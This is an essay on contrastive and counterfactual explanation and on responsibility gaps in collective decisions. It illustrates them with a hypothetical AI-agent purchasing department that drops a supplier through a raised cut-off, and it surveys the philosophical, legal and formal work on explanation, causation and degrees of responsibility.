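# Contrastive and counterfactual explanation of outcomes that no one decided

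## What is there to explain when no one decided?

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another, while a counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for another outcome to occur. Philosophers have worked on these two related kinds of explanation for decades. In the late 2010s, lawyers and computer scientists took up counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected by them.

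Neither contrastive nor counterfactual explanation has to mention what anybody was thinking. That makes them interesting for organizations, where the members' actions can produce an outcome without a decider, meaning a result that no member chose as such. Someone may still want to know why it happened, particularly the organization's principal, the person or body it acts for and answers to (an owner, a board, a ministry). But if the principal asks for the reason behind the outcome, there may not be one.

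### A supplier that no one chose to drop

In a hypothetical case, a company has handed its purchasing to a department of AI agents. The department scores every supplier on price and on delivery, and a supplier stays on the approved list if the average of its two scores reaches a cut-off. One supplier scores 60 on price and 72 on delivery, for an average of 66. The cut-off used to be 65, but a routine that the department runs to keep the list short has raised it to 70, so the supplier is dropped. Five reviewing agents then receive the shortened list, without the names of the dropped suppliers, and approve it 5 to 0.

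The company's board is the principal. Suppose a director asks why the department dropped this supplier. Each step can be explained. The 66 follows from the two scores and their equal weights, the routine raised the cut-off to shorten the list, and the reviewers approved the names in front of them. But none of this is a reason for dropping the supplier, because no agent considered whether to drop it at any step. It matters little that the agents are AI, since a clerk with a spreadsheet and five busy managers could produce the same result.

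### Reason, cause and difference

The director's "why?" could mean at least three things: what reason someone had for choosing to drop the supplier, what caused the supplier to lose its place, or what would have had to be different for the supplier to keep it.

A reason explanation cites the considerations for which someone chose an option. Philosophers distinguish these from considerations that merely count in favor of the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in favor of it, but a corrupt minister might introduce it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, and that would then be her reason. In the purchasing case, someone can always find a consideration afterward that counts in favor of what happened. For example, a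 poor price score of 60 may be a good reason to drop a supplier, but it isn't the reason the department dropped this one, because no one acted on it.

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) gave a test for when it makes sense to look for a reason. She defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question still applies when the answer is "for no particular reason", because the person chose, if only on a whim. It does not apply when the answer is "I did not know I was doing that". The two cases can look alike from outside, since neither answer gives a reason, but somebody made a choice only in the first. The five reviewers would have to give the second answer about the supplier.

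Whoever installed the routine decided to limit the length of a list, without knowing that this would drop this supplier. This illustrates another point of Anscombe's, that the same action can have many true descriptions and the person doing it may know it under only some of them. The board should probably hear the reason for the routine, but it is a reason for having short lists, and it would have been the same if the routine had removed some other company.

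(There is an awkward case in between. Anscombe imagines a man who pumps poisoned water into a house, knows what it will do to the people inside, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Someone who sets a cut-off knowing exactly which suppliers it will remove is in a similar position, and few boards would accept the excuse. In the purchasing example no one knew.)

Causes, unlike reasons, don't require anyone to have made a choice, but an outcome has many of them. Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts with the example of a fire. The oxygen and the spark both caused it, but normally only the spark explains it. The supplier's removal also has many causes, including the price it quoted, the equal weights, the raised cut-off and the electricity that kept the servers running. A director given the full list would learn little about why the supplier was removed.

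Lipton's way out is to notice that many why-questions contain a comparison. What happened is the fact, and the alternative with which the question compares it is the foil. In the example the fact is that the supplier lost its place and the foil, for most purposes, is that it kept its place. A difference-maker is a factor whose presence or absence separates the fact from the foil. The raised cut-off is one, since 66 clears 65 and misses 70. The electricity isn't, since it was on either way. With another foil the answer changes: if the director asks why this supplier went rather than one that scored above 70, the cut-off drops out, because both suppliers faced the same one, and the difference lies in their scores. (How to state precisely what such a question asks for is a matter of dispute among philosophers.)

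A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have brought the foil about. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refused you a loan because you earn £30,000 but would have lent to you if you had earned £45,000. They stress that such a statement describes how the result depends on outside facts and does not convey the system's internal logic, which in modern machine learning can involve millions of variables. Two such statements are true of the supplier, and neither mentions anyone's choice. It would have kept its place if the cut-off had stayed at 65, and it would also have kept its place if it had scored 80 on delivery, because 60 and 80 average to 70.

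When somebody does decide, all three questions tend to have the same answer, which may be why people seldom separate them. Suppose a purchasing manager had removed the supplier for late deliveries. Lateness would then be the manager's reason, a cause of the removal by way of the manager, and very likely the thing that would have had to differ for the supplier to stay. When the routine removes the supplier instead, the removal still has causes, and some changes would still have prevented it, but no one's reason explains it.

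### How an outcome comes to lack a decider

A procedure that combines votes can produce an outcome that no one decided. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy safety equipment. They agree that the sacrifice is right only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. The first employee doubts that the equipment works, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third can't bear the loss, so each of them opposes the sacrifice. Yet two of the three say yes on each issue. If a chairperson takes a vote on each issue and derives the decision from the results, the group will make the sacrifice even though every member opposes it.

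Pettit draws a conclusion from such cases that cuts against the phrase "no one decided". Groups that hold themselves to consistent judgments in this way are, on Pettit's view, agents in their own right, so perhaps the group decided, and did so for the reasons it had endorsed. For the three employees this is a serious reply, since the group really did pass judgment on each consideration. It is less convincing for the purchasing department. A defender of group agency could say that the department dropped the supplier because 66 is below 70, but that only restates the rule, and asking why the cut-off was 70 rather than 65 leads back to a routine concerned with the length of a list. The definition of an outcome without a decider speaks of members partly for this reason: it leaves open whether the group as a whole is an agent. (It also leaves open whether any single member could have prevented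 the outcome, which is a question with formal answers of its own.)

Separate tasks can also combine to produce an outcome that was nobody's task. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that when agents delegate work to one another, there may be no single agent who is fully responsible for the result, and that linking an outcome to all the earlier actions that contributed to it is hard even for one agent working alone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which presents case studies of AI agents with human owners, describes how responsibility also spreads across owners, users and designers when agents trigger one another's behavior. Both works discuss responsibility rather than choice, and a person can be responsible for something they never chose, for instance through negligence. But the mechanism they describe would also spread choices across many parties.

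An outcome can also come from a rule that runs unattended. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes an AI agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running. On this account, the agent starts on a schedule or a trigger, reads new information and acts, and it stores the instruction without the purpose behind it. The paper also cites a survey in which 82 percent of organizations found agents running that nobody had approved. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figure is rough.

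The rule can be simple. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a form letter. In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. A tax officer keyed some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the resulting letter before it went out. It stated that the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich paid it. The office later maintained that it had never waived the interest.

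All three judges read the letter as accepting the sum in full discharge of the debt. Two of them held that there had been no decision to waive the interest, because a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that makes the conclusion final, and no one had reached a conclusion about the interest. The third judge, Kerr, dissented, arguing that people can make decisions without any explicit mental engagement, and can make decisions that don't match their intentions. The judges disagreed about what counts as a decision in law. Who was right hardly matters for explanation, because even on Kerr's view no reason of the officer's explains the waiver. The letter said what it did because the template produced a sentence that the officer did not expect.

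The majority thought that situations of this type were unlikely to arise very often. Legislators have since had to plan for systems that routinely make official decisions, and in Australia they do so by designating a decision-maker in law. Under the *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from the federal Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the country's statutes, a statute that lets a computer system decide must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The statute typically provides that the system's decision "is taken to be made by" that person. This settles who must answer for the decision but does not supply a reason for it, because a department head who is legally treated as having made ten thousand automated refusals may never have thought about any of them.

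### What a principal may want an explanation for

How much a missing reason matters depends on how the principal intends to use the explanation. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for a person subject to an automated decision: to understand it, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what they could change to get a better result next time. In the example, that person is the supplier. The board is on the other side and has at least four purposes of its own.

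The board may want to correct the department so that good suppliers stop disappearing. To do that, it needs a difference-maker it can control. The cut-off is one, since the board can order it back to 65 without learning anything about anyone's motives. A higher delivery score would have saved the supplier just as surely, but the board does not control that score.

A single counterfactual is less useful if the board wants to predict which suppliers will be dropped next. The board can't infer next quarter's cut-off from the fact that the supplier would have survived a cut-off of 65. It has to know when the routine raises the cut-off and by how much. The supplier has the same problem, because the advice to reach 80 on delivery is good only while the cut-off stays at 70.

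The board may also want to contest the outcome, perhaps because the supplier has complained that its delivery score is wrong. The board then needs a counterfactual, which shows whether the mistake changed the outcome. If the true delivery score was 75, the average would have been 67.5 and the supplier would still have lost its place. If the true score was 80 or more, the supplier lost its place because of the mistake.

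Finally, the board may want to hold someone to account, and this is where the loss of a reason looks most serious. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adopts Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. A cut-off can't be such an actor. The paper argues that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions contain no one who can fill that role, and that no amount of effort will produce one unless the arrangement changes. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) identifies the assumption that fails in such cases. It claims that every accountability framework from Roman law onward assumes each consequential outcome has at least one identifiable agent who was involved enough, and knew enough, to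 bear responsibility. That claim is probably too sweeping, since strict liability makes manufacturers pay for defects they could not have known about, but a board usually does hope to find such an agent. The five reviewers don't qualify, because they were involved but did not know enough.

In practice, people pursue these purposes together. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which reports the concerns of people who govern AI agents in companies, calls for a trace of accountability so that problems have a clear owner and get fixed quickly. The purposes are separate in the purchasing example, because the board can fix the cut-off right away, but there is no one whose reasons for dropping the supplier it could examine.

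The board could keep looking for a reason, and perhaps end up with one that somebody came up with afterwards. Or it could ask what made the difference between dropping the supplier and keeping it, or what would have had to be different for the supplier to stay. These questions have several true answers, and whoever reports to the board can choose which ones it hears. Should a principal still ask them?

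## Can an outcome occur that no single member could have prevented?

When no one chose an outcome, a director may still want to know who could have stopped it. That question is about power, not motives, so it can have an answer even if nobody considered the outcome. In the purchasing department, the obvious candidates are the five reviewers who approved the shortened list. If only one of them had voted no, the vote would have been 4 to 1, and the supplier would still have lost its place.

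Outcomes like this make up a responsibility gap, the set of outcomes of a decision procedure that no single member was ever able to prevent. (Some writers say "void" instead of "gap". Others use "responsibility gap" for harms caused by machines that can't be held morally responsible, which is a different problem.)

### When could a member have prevented it?

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) give a mathematical test for whether a member could have prevented an outcome. They represent a procedure as a tree. At each fork one or more members act, their actions together determine which branch the procedure follows, and every path ends in yes or no. A member can secure an outcome from a given fork if some plan of action leads to that outcome whatever the other members do. Working backward from the ends of the tree shows who can secure each outcome, since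 a member can secure yes at a fork if one of its actions leads only to points from which it can still secure yes.

A member is responsible for an outcome if, at some decision point on the path the group actually took, that member could have secured the opposite outcome. If no member meets this condition, the outcome lies in the responsibility gap.

One of their examples is the launch of American Minuteman II missiles. Only the president can authorize a launch, and two officers must then turn their keys simultaneously. The keys are 12 feet apart so that nobody can turn both. If the missiles fly, all three people are responsible, because any one of them could have prevented it. But if the country is under nuclear attack and the missiles stay in their silos, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have prevented that alone. The president can't make the officers turn their keys, and neither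 officer can make the other do so.

Naumov and Tao model the US Senate, where the vice president votes only to break a tie, as two senators who vote by paper ballot. If the senators disagree, the vice president settles the matter and is responsible for the result. If they agree, no one is responsible. Either senator could have forced a tie by voting the other way, but the vice president might then have broken it in favor of the same result.

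In Naumov and Tao's third example, a dean can decide a question or refer it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No committee member is ever responsible, even when the vote is 2 to 1 and either member of the majority could have reversed the result by switching. The test depends on what a member could guarantee when voting, and someone who doesn't know how the others will vote can guarantee nothing. The dean is always responsible, because the dean could have decided the question either way instead of referring it. Naumov and Tao remark that administrators like to delegate unpopular decisions to committees, but by this test delegating doesn't remove their responsibility.

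### Why closing the gap takes a dictator

Naumov and Tao call a member a dictator at a fork if that member can secure either outcome from there. They prove that when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if every path passes through a fork with a dictator. Different paths can have different dictators, so they call such a procedure an elected dictatorship.

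One direction is easy. If a path has a dictator, then whatever outcome it ends in, the dictator could have secured the other one.

For the other direction, suppose that a procedure has no gap but that one of its paths has no dictator. Someone must be responsible for the outcome of that path, so at some fork on it someone can secure yes or no. Suppose that at the earliest such fork Ann can secure yes. She isn't a dictator, so she can't secure no, and nobody else can either, because Ann could always defeat them. If Ann follows her plan for reaching yes, her action at each step can lead to a fork where she still can't secure no. The procedure can therefore reach yes without anyone having been able to secure no along the way. That yes lies in the gap, which contradicts the assumption that there was none.

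The argument works only if there are exactly two outcomes. With three, a member may be able to block any particular outcome without being able to choose between the other two, and Naumov and Tao give an example with no gap and no dictator. This limits the theorem in practice, since a purchasing department could put a supplier on probation as a third option.

The test can give the wrong answer when members have imperfect information. Suppose Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob draws one. Once Alice has arranged the straws, Bob could get the other result by choosing the other straw, so the test makes him responsible for drawing the wrong one, which is absurd because he can't tell them apart. Naumov and Tao therefore require that a member also know how to secure the other outcome. A dictator on every path who knows how to secure either outcome is then still enough to rule out a gap,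 but is no longer necessary. Every procedure without a gap must meet only a weaker condition, that on each path someone knows how to secure one outcome and has some way, known or not, of securing the other. Meeting this condition isn't always enough to rule out a gap. If Bob can also concede before he draws, he meets it, but if he draws and loses, nobody knew how to prevent the loss.

### The vote of 5 to 0

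Suppose the purchasing panel decides by simple majority, the reviewers vote simultaneously, and rejecting the list would have kept the supplier on it. No reviewer can guarantee either result alone, so whatever the result, even 3 to 2, no single reviewer could have been sure of preventing it.

A less demanding question, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether changing one vote would have changed the result if the other votes had stayed the same. The answer is yes for each of the three reviewers in the majority when the vote is 3 to 2, but no for everyone when it is 5 to 0. In the 5 to 0 case, changing two votes wouldn't have been enough either, since the list would still have passed 3 to 2. Changing any three would have been enough. Five reviewers can form ten different groups of three, so there are ten smallest changes to the votes that would have saved the supplier.

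There may be no single reviewer who could have changed the result, even though any of ten combinations of reviewers could have. These combinations are of little use to a board looking for a culprit, because every reviewer appears in them equally often. They do show the board exactly what would have had to differ, and that the approval wasn't close. The ten are interchangeable here, but different counterfactual explanations of the same outcome are not always interchangeable.

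Whether there is a gap also depends on where the tree begins. If it begins with the board, which could have kept purchasing decisions for itself, the board is in the dean's position and is responsible for every supplier the department ever drops. That doesn't help explain what happened to this one. The tree could also begin with whoever installed the routine, since the cut-off would have stayed at 65 without it. But if the supplier's scores were not yet in, leaving the routine out would not have guaranteed that the supplier was kept, because an average of 60 fails at either cut-off.

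### Counting causes when there are too many

A 5 to 0 vote is overdetermined, meaning that it has more votes than its result needed. The but-for test works badly in such cases. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) describe three walkers who together lift a tree trunk off a trapped jogger. Any two of them could have freed the jogger without the third, so by the but-for test nobody's lifting caused the rescue.

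Their remedy comes from legal theory. An action is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of things that actually happened and that was enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without that action. Any two walkers can lift the trunk and one can't, so all three are causes. On the panel, any three yes votes are enough to approve the list and two are not. Each reviewer belongs to six of the ten groups of three, so each reviewer's vote caused the approval, even though changing any one vote would not have changed the result.

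The test counts many things as causes, perhaps too many for a board's purposes. The electricity that kept the servers running qualifies, since it is also a necessary element of a sufficient set. Braham and van Hees point out in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018) that by this test even Al Gore's voters in Florida helped to cause George W. Bush's victory there in 2000. Together with Ralph Nader's voters, they were numerous enough to elect Nader, but they didn't.

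*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes that a member's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that member alone. If a candidate wins an election 11 to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. On the purchasing panel, two others must switch, so each reviewer has degree 1/3. In a 3 to 2 vote, each of the three yes votes has degree 1 because nobody else has to switch, and the two no votes have degree 0.

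These degrees can add up to more than 1; five reviewers at 1/3 each total 5/3. Dividing a fixed total requires a different rule, and *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) argues for the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The paper shows that, given a measure of how blameworthy each possible group is, this is the only division that meets certain axioms. One axiom requires individual blame to add up to the blame of the whole group. Another requires that someone who contributes more to every group's blame in one situation than in a second also gets more blame in the first.

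For a vote, a reviewer's Shapley value is the probability that their yes vote completes the majority when the yes votes are counted in random order. At 5 to 0, the third yes completes the majority, and each reviewer is equally likely to be third, so each gets 1/5. At 3 to 2, approval needs all three yes votes, so each yes voter gets 1/3.

| Vote on the list | Smallest changes that reverse it | Degree of responsibility of each yes vote | Shapley share of each yes vote |
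|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | ten groups of three votes | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 to 1 | six groups of two votes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 to 2 | any one of three votes | 1 | 1/3 |

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) combine the necessary-element test with Shapley division and extend both to outcomes that depend partly on chance. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, and neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. A group's value is the probability of a crash if its members do what they did while everyone else tries to avoid one. The value is 1 for both cars together, 0.6 for the first alone, 0.2 for the second alone and 0.12 for neither, since both might have braked and slid. Averaging what each car adds over the two possible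 orders gives the first car ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64 and the second ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car gets more because it had more power to prevent the crash. The remaining 0.12 is the chance of a crash even if both had braked, and it is assigned to neither car.

The fractions 1/3 and 1/5 measure different things, so they aren't competing estimates of a reviewer's real share. The degree of responsibility measures how far a vote was from being decisive, while the Shapley value divides a total. It's not obvious that there is a fixed total to divide, or that a sixth yes vote would have made the first five reviewers less involved. The numbers also depend on how the situation is modeled. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2 in a model that records only who threw,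 and 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later paper on the same definitions, acknowledges that there isn't necessarily a "right" model.

### Making sure that someone could have stopped it

An organization can try to narrow the responsibility gap by arranging its procedures, for example by having members act in turn, instead of dividing up responsibility afterward. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) imagine a dance team of one woman and two men that needs a woman and a man in matching costumes. Each dancer owns a red, a white and a blue one. If they choose independently and the woman matches neither man, no one could have guaranteed a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she chooses first,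 either man could match her, so both men are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion and consider it a defect too, because each man can blame the other.

Taking turns doesn't always give a single member the power to prevent an outcome. In many US states, a death row prisoner gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board goes first and refuses, the governor can't overrule it. The board couldn't have saved the prisoner alone either, since the governor might also have refused. For the purchasing panel, taking turns would work only if the first four reviewers split 2 to 2, leaving the fifth to decide. If the list passes any other way, no reviewer could have stopped it alone at any point.

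It can also be hard to find out whether a procedure has a gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that for procedures written compactly as logical formulas, the problem is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, which means it is generally believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. A board with five reviewers can check its procedure by hand, but checking may be infeasible for a board with hundreds of agents.

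When no member could have prevented an outcome, one of them may still have been able to put someone in a position to prevent it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviewed because the chair never assigned it to a reviewer. No reviewer is responsible, but the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is. They call this second-order responsibility, and the definition can be repeated for third and higher orders. They prove that if n members each act once, in turn, and the bad outcome was avoidable, then someone is responsible at some order no higher than n.

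If a panel votes in turn and approves the list 5 to 0, the first three reviewers are responsible at the third order, and no one is responsible at a lower one. Had the third reviewer voted no, the fourth could have done the same, and the fifth could then have rejected the list alone. Someone is therefore responsible, as the theorem implies, but the third reviewer could have guaranteed only that the fourth would have the chance to give the fifth the deciding vote. A board may reasonably wonder whether responsibility this remote is worth assigning.

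Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, set a more demanding goal, that for every harmful outcome there are at least k members who could each have prevented it. In their example, there are three lakes and six factories. Each factory releases a load of pollutant into one of the two lakes next to it, and the fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. Two AI agents control three factories each. Either agent can put one load into each lake, after which the other can add at most two to any lake, so the fish survive. If fish die, each agent could have prevented it. They prove that whenever redistributing control can achieve this goal for k, it can do so with just k agents. They also give an efficient method for finding such an arrangement or showing that none exists.

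This doesn't require a dictator, because it requires responsible members only when the outcome is harmful. The purchasing department could get something similar by requiring a unanimous vote to drop a supplier. Any one of the five reviewers could then have kept the supplier on the list. The drawback is the same as in the missile example, but with the outcomes reversed, since no single reviewer could remove a bad supplier. A veto would also help little if reviewers couldn't see which names were missing.

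### Power to prevent and moral responsibility

All this work borrows the word "responsible" from ethics, perhaps without justification. The test of power to prevent goes back to the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 in order to argue against it, and Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge that he constructed cases where it fails. Even if the principle is true, it gives only a necessary condition for moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern write that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which seem necessary for moral questions. Mu and Najib don't claim to formalize moral responsibility either.

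The mismatch between being held responsible for an outcome and being able to prevent it is clearest in unanimous votes. Mohsen and Naumov describe three people who vote by paper ballot on whether to spare a cat and all vote to kill it. None could have guaranteed its survival, yet most people would hold all three responsible. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) likewise report in *Attributing Responsibility* that people sometimes hold individuals responsible for an outcome even when their contributions made no relevant difference to it.

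Braham and van Hees's account fits this judgment better. They hold that a person is responsible for an outcome if they are capable of acting as a moral agent, their action was a necessary element of a sufficient set, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome. No one needs to have controlled the result. Each of the cat's judges could have voted to spare it, so all three are responsible and there is no gap in responsibility.

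Gaps become rarer on this account, but they don't disappear. Two friends who forgot to agree on a meeting place, and who guess differently between two equally likely ones, are not responsible for missing each other, since neither had a better option. Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure with three or more possible outcomes never leaves a gap, and everyone responsible for a result is always responsible for the same features of it, then the procedure has a dictator. Without a dictator, such a procedure can rule out gaps only by allowing what they call fragmentation, where people responsible for the same result are responsible for different features of it. Suppose a hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Ben and Alice are theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. Alice's supporter is then responsible for the committee hiring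 a theorist but not for it hiring a man, while Charlie's supporter is responsible for it hiring a man but not a theorist.

Braham and van Hees (2011) argued that responsibility gaps in committees are too rare to matter much. Their argument covers cases like Pettit's three employees, who voted issue by issue for a sacrifice they all opposed. Each could have voted no on every issue, whatever they really thought, so by this argument all of them are responsible. The argument treats insincere voting as a reasonable option, which Pettit doesn't accept. In *The problem of no hands* (2021), Duijf and Van De Putte find that the argument works for Pettit's procedure but not in general. Even if members may vote insincerely, some procedures that derive a decision from votes on separate criteria still leave gaps. A procedure avoids them if, roughly speaking, each criterion always counts in the same direction.

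A gap can also come from what the members believe. Chockler and Halpern therefore separate blame from responsibility. They define blame as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. Only the marksman with that rifle has any responsibility for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care less about what a person knew than about what the person should have known.

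By this measure the five reviewers may be blameless. If they had good reason to believe that the list contained every acceptable supplier, they could not have expected a yes vote to exclude one. Braham and van Hees accept that justified false beliefs can leave no one responsible, but they think the conditions for this are too peculiar to worry about in committees. The purchasing department would create those conditions whenever it gave trusting reviewers a list that omitted acceptable suppliers.

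## What does "why this rather than that" ask for?

A director who asks why the supplier lost its place may want to know why this supplier lost it rather than a rival, or why it happened this year rather than last year. Neither question is about what anyone was thinking or who could have stepped in. Philosophers have had trouble stating exactly what someone who asks a "rather than" question wants to know, and two of the best-known proposals fail in simple cases.

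A fact and its foil don't always exclude each other. A supplier can't both lose its place and keep it, but the department could have dropped both this supplier and its rival, and it still makes sense to ask why it dropped this one rather than the other. Lipton calls a contrast compatible when both things could have happened together, and he uses such contrasts to test each proposal.

### Three proposals and the cases that test them

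Under the exclusion model, we explain why the fact happened and then add that it ruled out the foil. Lipton's counterexample concerns paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. If Smith has paresis and Jones doesn't, we can explain why Smith rather than Jones got it by pointing out that only Smith had syphilis. But Smith's paresis didn't prevent Jones from getting it too, so the second step is false.

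The model also fails when fact and foil do exclude each other. Suppose Johnson beats Christie and Williams in a race at high altitude, where Johnson and Williams run well but Christie doesn't. The altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won, but not why Johnson rather than Williams did. On the exclusion model, the altitude would have to explain both or neither, since Johnson's victory ruled out a win by Christie and a win by Williams equally.

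David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, argued that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. Nobody could give all of that history, and by saying "rather than" the questioner indicates which part to give. That part should belong to the history of the fact but would not have belonged to the history of the foil, had the foil happened instead. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains also helped to bring him to Melbourne, but it doesn't answer the question because it would equally have helped to bring him to Oxford.

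This gives the right result for the race, since the altitude would also have been a cause of a victory by Williams. But Lipton shows that almost any cause of the fact passes the test when fact and foil are compatible. Suppose Smith and Jones both had syphilis but only Smith got paresis. Smith's syphilis passes the test, because it caused his paresis and would not have caused Jones's, which only Jones's own syphilis could cause. Yet it can't explain why Smith rather than Jones got paresis. Likewise, a lack of food reserves in India would count as explaining why India rather than Egypt had a famine, even if Egypt had no reserves either.

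Lewis's own example also counts against his account. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford, even though it would still be a cause of the Monash trip and would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. Lipton considers a repair that requires that no cause of the same type would have produced the foil. This gives the right result when both universities invite Lewis. But it rules out a good explanation when only Monash does, because if Lewis goes only where he is invited, an invitation would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford.

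The purchasing department could run into the same problem. Imagine a rival that also scored 60 on price but scored 82 on delivery, and so kept its place with an average of 71. The dropped supplier's price score helped to cause its removal and would not have caused the rival's removal, so the score passes Lewis's test. But the two suppliers had the same price score and differed in delivery.

Lipton's own proposal starts from John Stuart Mill's method of difference. To find the cause of something, Mill compared a case where it occurs with a similar case where it doesn't, and looked for a circumstance present in only one of them. Under Lipton's difference condition, an explanation of why this happened rather than that must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case where the foil didn't happen. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast with Jones if Jones didn't have syphilis,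 and the Monash invitation explains the contrast with Oxford if Oxford didn't send one.

The condition also explains how people who seem to disagree about a cause can both be right, because each has a different comparison in mind. In an example Lipton takes from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, an Indian peasant explains a famine by a drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to store enough food. The peasant is comparing this year with other years, when there was no drought. The official is comparing India with other countries, and if those countries had the same drought but larger reserves, the drought can't be what set India apart.

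### One supplier, two foils

Suppose the director can make two comparisons. A rival scored 70 on price and 72 on delivery this year and stayed on the list. The supplier had the same scores last year as this year and also stayed, because the cut-off was then 65.

| | Price | Delivery | Average | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier this year | 60 | 72 | 66 | 70 | lost its place |
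| A rival this year | 70 | 72 | 71 | 70 | kept its place |
| The supplier last year | 60 | 72 | 66 | 65 | kept its place |

Why did this supplier rather than its rival lose its place? Both suppliers faced the same cut-off and had the same delivery score, so the difference was price. Why did it lose its place this year rather than last year? Neither of its scores had changed, so the difference was the cut-off.

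The two answers don't compete, and once the director has chosen a foil, the scores and the cut-offs determine which of them is correct. If the director had asked about the rival and heard that a routine had raised the cut-off, the reply would have been a true statement about a cause of the removal, and it would not have answered the question. (A person who gets to choose the foil can therefore choose the answer, which is an obvious opening for abuse.)

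Neither answer mentions a reason. Lipton's condition requires only a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case it is contrasted with. That cause can be someone's reason, as when a manager drops a supplier for late deliveries, but it can also be a number in a table.

### Missing counterparts and multiple differences

Lipton admits that the difference condition is too simple. He doesn't say, for instance, how to tell which absence is the relevant counterpart. The fact that Cambridge didn't invite Lewis doesn't help explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford. The missing invitation clearly has to be one from Oxford, but Lipton wants a principle for identifying it and doesn't have one. Under the purchasing department's rule, the counterpart is easy to identify because every supplier has exactly one price score and one delivery score. In a less orderly organization, it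 may be hard to say what in last year's work corresponds to a message that one agent sent another this year.

Some explanations cite an absence as the cause. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, give the example of milk that goes off because Clover didn't put it back in the fridge. Lipton's wording seems to require something present in the history of the fact, but here something is missing. They therefore amend the condition so that the difference can also be something present in the foil's history and absent from the fact's. But the milk would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it in the fridge, and nobody would explain the sour milk by mentioning the Queen. Lavelle and colleagues think the choice of foil excludes her. Someone who asks about the milk is normally comparing what happened with an ordinary day on which Clover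 puts it away, and the Queen doesn't put it away on that day either.

Absences matter a good deal when no one decided an outcome, because a natural complaint is that somebody failed to step in. Someone might say that no reviewer asked which names were missing from the list, or that no director looked at it. Either may be true, and the supplier might have stayed if a reviewer had asked or a director had looked. But if last year's reviewers didn't ask about missing names either, the failure to ask can't explain why the department dropped the supplier this year rather than last year. It might explain why this department dropped the supplier while another department, whose reviewers do ask, kept a similar one.

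Such a claim can be checked by supplying what was missing and seeing whether the foil follows, a test Lavelle and colleagues call difference closure. In their example, a housekeeper admits that he didn't water a houseplant but denies that this killed it. The plant had a fungal disease that kills plants whether or not anyone waters them, so the claim that it died for lack of water fails the test. The supplier's case passes, because with the rival's price score of 70, the supplier's average would have been 71, enough to keep its place.

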